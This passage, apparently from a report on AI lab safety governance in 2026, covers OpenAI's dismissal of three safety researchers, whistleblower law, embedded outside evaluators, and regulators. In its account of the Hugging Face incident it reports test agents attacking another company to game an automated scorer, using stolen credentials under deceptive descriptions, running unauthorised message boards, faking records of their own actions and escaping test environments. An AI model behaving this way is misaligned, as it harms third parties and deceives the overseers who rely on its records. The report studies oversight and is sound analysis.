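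OpenAI gave slightly more detail when reporters asked. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluator. "Went beyond" suggests that some of the mishandling happened in that work, which is roughly what Korbak says he heard. But if OpenAI's other claims are true, his account leaves out a good deal, perhaps because OpenAI never told him.

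OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and said the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly with outsiders. In public, OpenAI and the people it dismissed say they want the same things, and the letter quotes Pachocki with approval on the decline of monitorability.

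Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did not dismiss anyone for their safety views alone. Hundreds of its employees had signed the petition on pacing, and the company is not known to have punished the other signatories.

OpenAI might still have wanted to be rid of the most effective researchers. An executive can agree that monitorability matters and still resent a researcher who organises other companies to demand it. The researchers believe the reasons given were pretexts, partly because they varied so much. OpenAI dismissed three colleagues with similar views at about the same time, one over conversations with an evaluator, one over an inbox and one over contact with safety groups. But a broad search for leaks could also have found different conduct in each case, so the varied reasons don't strongly support either side.

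### Confidentiality rules as a security measure

OpenAI's published statements about the dismissals are mostly about trust and company policy. A stronger defence is that rules on sensitive information protect a lab against insider threats, and work only if the lab also enforces them against people it likes.

RAND's experts worried about talkative employees as well as spies. A security team can see that someone with access to design details messaged a person outside the company from a device the company does not control, and that the messages have since disappeared, but not what they said or why they were sent. A recruited spy and an idealistic researcher would leave the same traces, so the lab cannot safely exempt people who say they are working on safety. Even if the recipient is honest, their phone may be easier to hack than the lab's own systems.

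OpenAI had a recent reason to worry about its own staff. Before the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal, which does not give the date. The charge is unproven and has no known connection with the three researchers. Still, a security team that had just dealt with a suspected bug would probably be stricter about secret chats than it had been a year earlier.

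People who have complained about weak security at OpenAI should find this argument hard to dismiss. A lab that fixes the weak access controls William Saunders described to the Senate also has to enforce its rules against people who break them without stealing anything.

The argument depends on staff knowing the rules. If they learn a rule only when someone is punished for breaking it, they won't know which outside contacts are allowed, and the nervous ones will avoid them all. OpenAI wanted its safety staff to work closely with METR and other companies, so it never banned outside contact. It needed a rule that separated the contacts it wanted from the ones it didn't. The researchers say they had to work out which contacts were allowed as they went along.

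The defence is also a stronger argument for having a rule than for dismissing people who break it. An employer that believes someone made an honest mistake about an unsettled policy can warn them, restrict their access or move them to another project. Dismissal makes more sense for repeated or deliberate violations, which is what OpenAI alleges. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI warned any of the three after a first violation. By Aschenbrenner's account, the company had warned him before it dismissed him, although he thought the warning itself was unjust.

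### What neither side has published

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or when. It has published no findings from its investigation. An employer has decent reasons to withhold some of this. Publishing the secret would make the leak worse, and former staff have a claim to privacy and might sue. Those reasons are weaker for withholding the policies, since a rule about who may talk to an evaluator contains no design secrets.

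The researchers have published their letter and a few posts, but not the documents Balesni shared, Korbak's messages to METR or Wang's exchange with the IT department. They may no longer have this material, since they lost access to OpenAI's systems, and publishing it could break confidentiality agreements, which usually outlast a job. They invited OpenAI to write to them directly with specific concerns, though Balesni predicted that it would not.

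The letter's silence about Greenblatt, Signal and the phone checks is harder to explain. The authors had been in the September meetings and must have known what the security team was interested in. They may have seen no need to raise an accusation the public had not heard, since the Journal's detailed report came out about two weeks after the letter. They did address rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, saying that OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believed it was a mistake. More generally, Constantin reports, they deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

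Taken literally, that denial is hard to reconcile with Korbak's job, because METR could not have investigated the attack without confidential information. He presumably means that he never shared anything without permission, and OpenAI presumably means that he did. Outsiders cannot tell who is right until someone produces a document.

### Why the law probably does not protect these contacts

Within days, Congressman Greg Casar wrote that the case looked like OpenAI "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in a comment that Nolan reprints, said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. He explained that Californian law protects people who take a concern to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law that protects a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably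 shouldn't be one.

His reading matches the text of the statutes. METR's staff were investigators but not colleagues, so it is unclear whether the statutes would protect an employee who told them about a security weakness during their inquiry, even though OpenAI had asked METR to look for such weaknesses. The employee would have to rely on the company's permission, which the company could interpret afterwards. Legislators probably did not intend this result, since labs had barely begun to give outside evaluators access when they wrote the laws.

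The word "whistleblower" also fits neither side's account well. OpenAI describes careless or dishonest handling of secrets. The researchers describe ordinary work with partners the company had chosen, and they do not claim to have told outsiders about a hidden danger over its objections. They did argue inside OpenAI for safer practices. If they could show that those arguments included a protected report and contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. The law is meant to cover employees such as safety researchers. But a disagreement about how readable a model's reasoning should be is very different from a report of a specific and substantial danger, and no court has considered the question.

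Turner, Scorah and Koch object to the whole arrangement. They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. This is a little unfair as a description of the law or of OpenAI's policy, because a company can agree to open its records through one channel and still forbid employees to open others. The three are also advocates, who between them have worked in a lab and helped AI whistleblowers. They make a sounder, broader complaint that under a voluntary system the company decides both what the evaluator sees and which employee has said too much.

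### How a lawful dismissal can still silence others

Even if OpenAI is entirely right and each of the three broke a clear rule several times, their former colleagues do not know that. They know that three well-regarded people who worked with outside safety groups were dismissed suddenly, and that the company will not say exactly why. A cautious employee will assume that a wide range of conduct is forbidden.

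An engineer might notice that a monitoring tool misses some of the agents' network traffic. Someone at METR could tell in five minutes whether this is serious. The engineer might have asked them in August, but in October asking could look like a career risk. The legally protected alternative, a report to California's attorney general, is a drastic step for someone who only wants a second opinion. The engineer could still tell a manager, but if the manager says it can wait, the matter may end there.

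The researchers say their former colleagues have already become afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal until the dismissals, and that everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". In a post that NPR quotes, Wang warned staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups that "you could be next", which may itself have frightened a few people. These are allegations from three people who lost their jobs and have an interest in showing that the damage is wide, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

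The rule is meant to deter some outside contact, and OpenAI would be right to want an engineer to think twice before sending infrastructure diagrams to a friend. The harm comes when staff also stop making contacts that OpenAI approves of. The company could reduce this harm without revealing anything about the three researchers by publishing which outside organisations staff may talk to, what kinds of information they may discuss and who can approve an exception. The researchers asked for almost exactly this in their letter.

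### The January 2026 dismissal

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Forlini does not report whom Wang meant. One possible comparison is the senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch.

In both cases, OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had disagreed with the company and gave a reason unrelated to the disagreement. But in January it made a specific accusation, sexual discrimination, which the executive denies and which an employment tribunal or court could examine. In October it named only a category of misconduct. The January executive's concerns were about safety, so her case may indicate how OpenAI treats internal opposition, but it is not evidence of how the company treats warnings about security.

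### Congress and the months since

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Their letter, which Constantin summarises, contained 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

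The questions are better than the promise, which would cover any "safety information" shared with anyone. OpenAI would be foolish to make that promise, because it would protect an employee who posted the details of an unrepaired flaw. A promise limited to information shared with named evaluators and regulators would be more useful and harder to refuse.

The letter also described a warning that bears more directly on security than anything the three researchers are known to have said. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times and complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply had not mentioned it. If the account is accurate, OpenAI put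 its schedule ahead of a warning that was correct. The account does not suggest that OpenAI punished either employee.

OpenAI has since supplied some evidence that the two were right. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay overstates how well a monitor works, because its designers already know what the attack looked like. Even so, 30 hours is long enough to suggest that better monitoring in July could have stopped the agents before they reached another company's servers.

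The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply. As of early December, no reply appears to be public, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued over the dismissals. OpenAI also does not seem to have published new rules on how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, although its research leader said in October that the company strongly agreed with the people who asked for them.

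## Outside inspectors and official investigations, autumn 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine internal records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. By the end of November, Anthropic had opened its internal systems to six METR staff, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups, and California had sued OpenAI. Invited groups see only what a lab agrees to show them, and although officials can demand documents, they must first know there is something to ask about.

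### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They planned a two-day visit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about the data and later to fill gaps they had pointed out. They had six days on site in total.

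The extra visits gave the investigators much more material. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, including some they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Altogether they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could have ended their access after the first two days and still said it had allowed an inquiry.

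The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on data that OpenAI supplied at their request. They also could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. The inquiry could explain how the agents behaved during the agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, but its scope excluded their earlier misbehaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response.

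Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. But about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive.

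### What the outsiders added, and what they could not ask

OpenAI published its own findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, 26 August. The company named agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly earned. OpenAI also described the agents' worry about the scorer, so the two accounts differ in emphasis more than in fact. Still, Forlini credits METR and Redwood with explaining the attack as "an elaborate cover up".

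The investigators also counted about 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But investigators rely on such records to study an agent's behaviour, and METR could not rule out subtler fakes that it had missed.

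According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security alert of 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in late May. They ordered a rebuild of Artifactory, the software store that the agents were misusing, and the tests resumed. For a study of how labs treat warnings, this may be the most important fact about the incident, but the mandate that METR and Redwood had agreed to did not cover why the May observation failed to reach those leaders. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings, but OpenAI chose that adviser and wrote the report.

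OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but inspectors who depend on labs for future access have a reason to soften their criticism.

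After the inquiry, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, whom it suspected of passing design secrets to Greenblatt, an outsider it had allowed to read its transcripts. NPR reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the three, feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far that has not happened.

### Anthropic's terms

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside labs with ongoing, employee-like access. Apollo Research gave a practical reason in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release, but the trouble at Hugging Face began much earlier, with models still inside the company.

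Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help competitors or malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on risk.

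Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. METR announced in August, on its *Updates* page, that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

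Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Amodei had made the same comparison in September, and Gyges (2026) had already criticised it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argues that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR is too small and too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

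He is right about authority, and the terms announced in October don't change that. The record on independence is better than he expected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view that an evaluator wanting only to please Anthropic would have left out.

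The redactions are more worrying. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In the part of the assessment that reviewed the risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. The assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. If later reports are redacted as heavily, limiting redactions to those categories will have made little difference.

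### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, likewise wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee.

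| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
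| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce's terms also leave OpenAI with considerable control. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides on every request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the full report, so at least some directors will read the parts redacted from the public version. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, a simple and useful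 safeguard because the list can help readers identify what needs more scrutiny.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because an internal-only model drove the attack on Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce could find the same tendencies in a similar model and have to leave them out of its public report.

The other two agreements differ a good deal from each other. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems fair. He welcomes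 the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that OpenAI has not yet repaired, but less so for a finding about how a model behaved months earlier. Сизов's account of Anthropic's terms mentions no comparable waiting period.

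Another rule, more important to OpenAI employees with concerns to raise, bars Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company was ignoring a serious alert, but OpenAI would not confirm this and Apollo could not find the alert in the records, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps unverified claims out of technical reports, but it also lets OpenAI influence whether the public hears an employee's account.

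Both labs can still end their arrangements. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce will expire on their own, so OpenAI has little need to end them early. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### Who checks the protection of model weights?

These evaluators mostly do not examine security. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas of study, all about whether models subvert the controls on them. The work OpenAI has outlined for the other three groups is about alignment, monitoring and what happens inside a model. An evaluator could complete any of these tasks without learning how many employees can copy the model's weights.

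The closest thing to a security inspection has been METR's testing of the systems labs use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, it published a similar test at OpenAI, which a METR employee and a Redwood employee had carried out together. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. So a lab can let outsiders attack its defences and let them report publicly that they succeeded. But these defences are meant to stop misbehaving agents, and stopping a spy on the staff would depend on quite different ones.

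Anthropic's arrangement could extend to cover security. Under Amodei's September proposal, which Gyges quotes, evaluators would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has made commitments about securing its weights, so METR could in principle check those too. But the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports listed on METR's website cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research. METR's expertise is in models, and a specialist security firm would probably be better at checking security.

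Outside firms may already be reviewing labs' security. The Financial Times's report of 4 December drew on security reviews, but the public knows their conclusions only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. No lab has offered to publish such a review, even a shortened version that gives the lab's security level and leaves out the flaws.

### More inspectors, more ways to leak

Every inspector is another person a spy could bribe or whose laptop a hacker could steal. RAND's experts considered people the greatest threat to algorithmic secrets. An evaluator who visits several labs could also accidentally carry one lab's methods to another, which is easier to imagine given that METR shares a building.

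METR has also had security problems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

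METR already had rules against leaks. In February, it described six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The labs can further reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the data on their own premises and equipment, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

The security objection to outside inspectors is a good reason to choose them carefully and limit what they can copy, but a weak reason to have none. William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could once have stolen its best models. Six inspectors who could read records but not download weights would add little to that risk, and they might persuade the company to reduce it. The objection is stronger against evaluators with unrestricted access to a lab's training methods, because they could remember a method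 without copying anything.

### Officials who can compel answers

Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, which makes it a much stronger tool than the letters from members of Congress, whose questions OpenAI had answered only in part.

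On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its pilots, California sued the company. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this yet. To prove it, the state will need to show what OpenAI knew and when, so the May observation and the June and July alerts are central to the case. METR and Redwood could not examine these matters. If the case reaches trial, witnesses may have to explain under oath why the tests continued. A settlement could leave most of the evidence private.

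The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Nolan. The agency can demand documents, and its cases can end in binding orders, such as the 2020 privacy order that Attaullah Baig accused WhatsApp of violating. But it usually investigates in private, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement.

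The European Commission has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported when the powers took effect. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

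Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model after its release but not while it is escaping a lab's controls during testing. The Commission has clearer authority over the protection of model weights, at least for models on the market, because the Act's cybersecurity duty covers them.

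### Three past cases as a test

Employee-like access would probably have been enough for an outside evaluator to learn of the 2023 breach. OpenAI told its staff about the hacker at an all-hands meeting, so an evaluator with that access could have heard the news that day, fifteen months before the public did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner showed his memo to a few colleagues and then to board members, so an outside evaluator would have seen it only if one of them had passed it on. But under Anthropic's terms, an employee with the same worry could ask someone from METR whether it was sound, with the company's encouragement. This would make METR close to the independent recipient that the Right to Warn signatories asked for, though the employee would lack clear legal protection.

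The German wiki is a test case for invited inquiries. METR and Redwood visited three times between 29 July and 16 August, when OpenAI staff had probably known about the wiki for weeks. Several OpenAI researchers told the inspectors that the models tended to set up unauthorised message boards and had done so since at least May. But the agreed scope excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and the inspectors' report did not reveal the wiki.

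The table assumes that each mechanism existed at the time on its present terms. Most entries are judgements about what would have happened.

| Mechanism | 2023 breach | Aschenbrenner's memo | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited inquiry, like METR and Redwood's | No; OpenAI would first have had to admit the breach | No | No; the investigators were on site but could not pursue the wider pattern |
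| Employee-like access on Anthropic's terms | Probably, within weeks | Possibly, if he or a colleague had shown it to the evaluators | Probably, within weeks, if they could see the monitoring records |
| OpenAI's pilots | Unlikely; outside the agreed subjects | Unlikely; OpenAI would have had to confirm it, or the evaluators to find other proof | Possibly, after some months, if they were reviewing the right training run |
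| California or the Federal Trade Commission | Only after a tip, and then perhaps a year or more | Only after a tip or through a broad demand for records | Too late; California's subpoena came about four weeks after the public found out |
| European Commission | Perhaps to officials within days, if OpenAI had reported it; not necessarily to the public | Only after a complaint | OpenAI sent officials a report, but the Commission would not say when |

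## How much a few disputed cases can show

Fourteen cases bear on how AI companies treat people who warn them about danger. In every case where the company fired an employee, it denies that the warning was the reason.

The table below includes Nathan Labenz, Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider in 2022. He describes the experience in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with Karl Koch, who founded the initiative (AIWI). Labenz thought the testing was too small and the safeguards ineffective. He asked friends in AI safety for advice and then told a board member about his concerns. OpenAI removed him from the programme and, by his account, objected that he had talked to outsiders. Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he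 thought the labs were being reckless.

| Case | About security? | Route | Company's response | Link between concern and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Microsoft, 2016–20 | Yes, in login software | Response team, product managers, executives | Declined to act | Refusal admitted; commercial motive alleged |
| Labenz, OpenAI, 2022 | No | Friends in AI safety, then a board member | Removal from the testing programme | Alleged |
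| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Yes | Colleagues, leadership, board | Official warning, later dismissal | Warning alleged; dismissal disputed |
| Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Partly | Managers, OpenAI, a public post, officials | Demand that he delete the post | Alleged |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | No | Refusal to sign exit papers | Threat to his equity | None; documented terms for everyone who left |
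| Complainants to the SEC, OpenAI, 2024 | No | Regulator | Defence of its policy | No punishment claimed |
| Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Senate, after he had left | None known | No punishment claimed |
| Baig, Meta, 2021–25 | Yes, of user data | Managers, chief executive, SEC | Poor reviews, then dismissal | Disputed |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, January 2026 | No | Internal objection | Dismissal | Disputed |
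| Two employees worried about monitoring, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Executives | Tests went ahead | Reason alleged; no punishment claimed |
| Staff who wanted a wider inquiry into agents, OpenAI, 2026 | Partly | Internal | Resistance from colleagues | Disputed as to lawyers; otherwise alleged |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | No | Chief executive | Google signed the contract | No punishment claimed |
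| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | No | Resignation, public posts, city council | None known | No punishment claimed |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Mostly no | Internal argument, evaluators, outside groups | Dismissal | Disputed |

Only five of the fourteen cases are clearly about security, and two of those ended in a dismissal. One of the two people dismissed, Baig, had complained about WhatsApp's user data. The other, Aschenbrenner, is the only person in the table who lost a job at a frontier lab after warning it that its models and methods were poorly protected. His case is disputed, and a single case isn't enough to estimate how often such dismissals happen.

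No case in the table is a documented or admitted punishment for a warning. Kokotajlo's is the best documented, but OpenAI gave the same exit papers to everyone who left. Those papers are still better evidence about the company than any of the dismissals, because we can judge a written policy covering hundreds of people without guessing at a manager's motives.

Later events supported Harris's warning and the two employees' warning about monitoring. No one alleges a punishment in either case, and by the available accounts, the companies listened but continued as before.

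### How many cases stay hidden

Outsiders can't count the cases in which a company silences someone completely. OpenAI's exit agreements came close to doing this by forbidding people to mention the agreements themselves. People can get round such terms by speaking anonymously, but they still risk being identified. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which 16 rest on anonymous disclosures to journalists. In one of these, OpenAI's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could search staff messages, email and documents to work out who had access to leaked information. Such a tool can legitimately be used to catch spies, but an employee who knows about it may decide not to call a reporter.

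How much a few known cases can show depends on what share of all cases becomes public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders know of three cases in which labs punished people for security warnings. If one case in ten becomes public, there were about 30 in all. If one in two does, there were about six. The three cases alone can't show whether the practice is widespread or limited to a handful of bad decisions. Even if one in ten is right, chance adds more uncertainty, because 30 real cases would produce exactly three public ones only about a quarter of the time.

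Some kinds of treatment are also easier for outsiders to see than others. A dismissed researcher has a grievance and no job to protect, while someone whose manager stops inviting them to meetings usually stays in the job and says nothing publicly. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a lab dismisses four people and quietly discourages a hundred. If half of the dismissals and one in fifty of the quieter cases become public, outsiders will know of two of each. Dismissals will then make up half of the publicly known cases but only about 4% of all cases.

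Warnings that a lab handled well also rarely become public. When an engineer reports a flaw and the security team fixes it that week, newspapers are unlikely to cover it. Three punishments among ten warnings would be damning, but three among a thousand would be poor evidence of a general practice, even though they would still be wrong.

Encouraging findings have the same problem. AIWI reports that some change at the company followed in all six of its named cases, which come from several technology companies. These cases don't show an employee's odds of success, because a warning that changed nothing is less likely to become well known.

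### Why a dismissed employee may blame the warning

People who lose their jobs after giving a warning have good reasons to connect the two. Being fired for telling the truth is better for a career than being fired for mishandling documents, and it may support a legal claim that a dismissal for poor performance would not. Many will sincerely believe that the warning was the cause. Someone who has argued with management for a year is likely to see the dismissal as a result of that argument, and may be right.

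Employers have the opposite motive. A company that wants to punish someone for raising a concern can usually find a rule the person has broken, especially where confidentiality rules are broad or unsettled. Writing about the executive OpenAI dismissed in January, Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. They think this also sends a message to the remaining staff.

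Cases that never become public make retaliation look rarer than it is, while mistaken or self-serving accounts make it look more common. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### How far a disputed dismissal should move an opinion

A disputed dismissal is still evidence. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how much more often such dismissals happen at labs that retaliate than at labs that don't. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

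*odds after the news = odds before the news × how many times likelier the news is if the lab retaliates*

Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that a lab has a retaliatory culture, meaning that it regularly punishes people for warnings, and that it doesn't. The odds are 1 to 1. Suppose a disputed dismissal is three times likelier at a retaliatory lab. The odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

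| Belief before the news | If the dismissal is 3 times likelier at a retaliatory lab | If it is 1.5 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |

Two reasonable people can read the same article about OpenAI and reach very different conclusions, partly because they held different beliefs before reading it.

The multiplier is harder to choose. Labs with valuable secrets dismiss people for leaking whether or not they retaliate against critics, and some of those dismissed will also have made complaints. If a strict but fair lab would have nearly as many disputed dismissals as a lab that retaliates, the multiplier is close to one, and news of these dismissals should change the estimate very little. The details of a case can raise the multiplier. For example, a performance review that marks someone down for their security complaints, as Baig alleges,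 would be many times more likely at a company that retaliates than at one that doesn't.

### When several cases count as one

Multiplying the odds again for each new case is valid only if the cases are independent. Three independent dismissals, each three times as likely at a retaliatory lab as at one that doesn't retaliate, would move even odds to 27 to 1, or about a 96% probability that the lab retaliates. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni at about the same time, so their dismissals may not be independent.

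The three dismissals aren't independent evidence, because they seem to have come out of one search for a leak. Whether the security team overreacted to The Information's article or was right to be alarmed, that one fact would help explain all three. Treated as a single event, they put the probability that the lab is retaliatory at 75%. Each dismissal after the first may add a little, because the company had to decide about each person separately. If the second and third are each 1.2 times as likely at a retaliatory lab as at other labs, given the first, the probability rises to about 81%.

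Aschenbrenner's dismissal came more than two years before the 2026 cases, so it adds more evidence to them than they add to one another. But OpenAI objected to contact with outsiders when it dismissed him, as it did when it removed Labenz and, according to Korbak and Balesni, when it dismissed them. A suspicious reader will see this objection as a convenient excuse that the company has used for four years.

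Warnings and breaches of confidentiality could go together even at a lab that never punished a warning, because the concern that leads someone to write to the board can also lead them to talk to outsiders. People who worry that their company is doing something dangerous want a second opinion, and the best-informed people to ask often work elsewhere.

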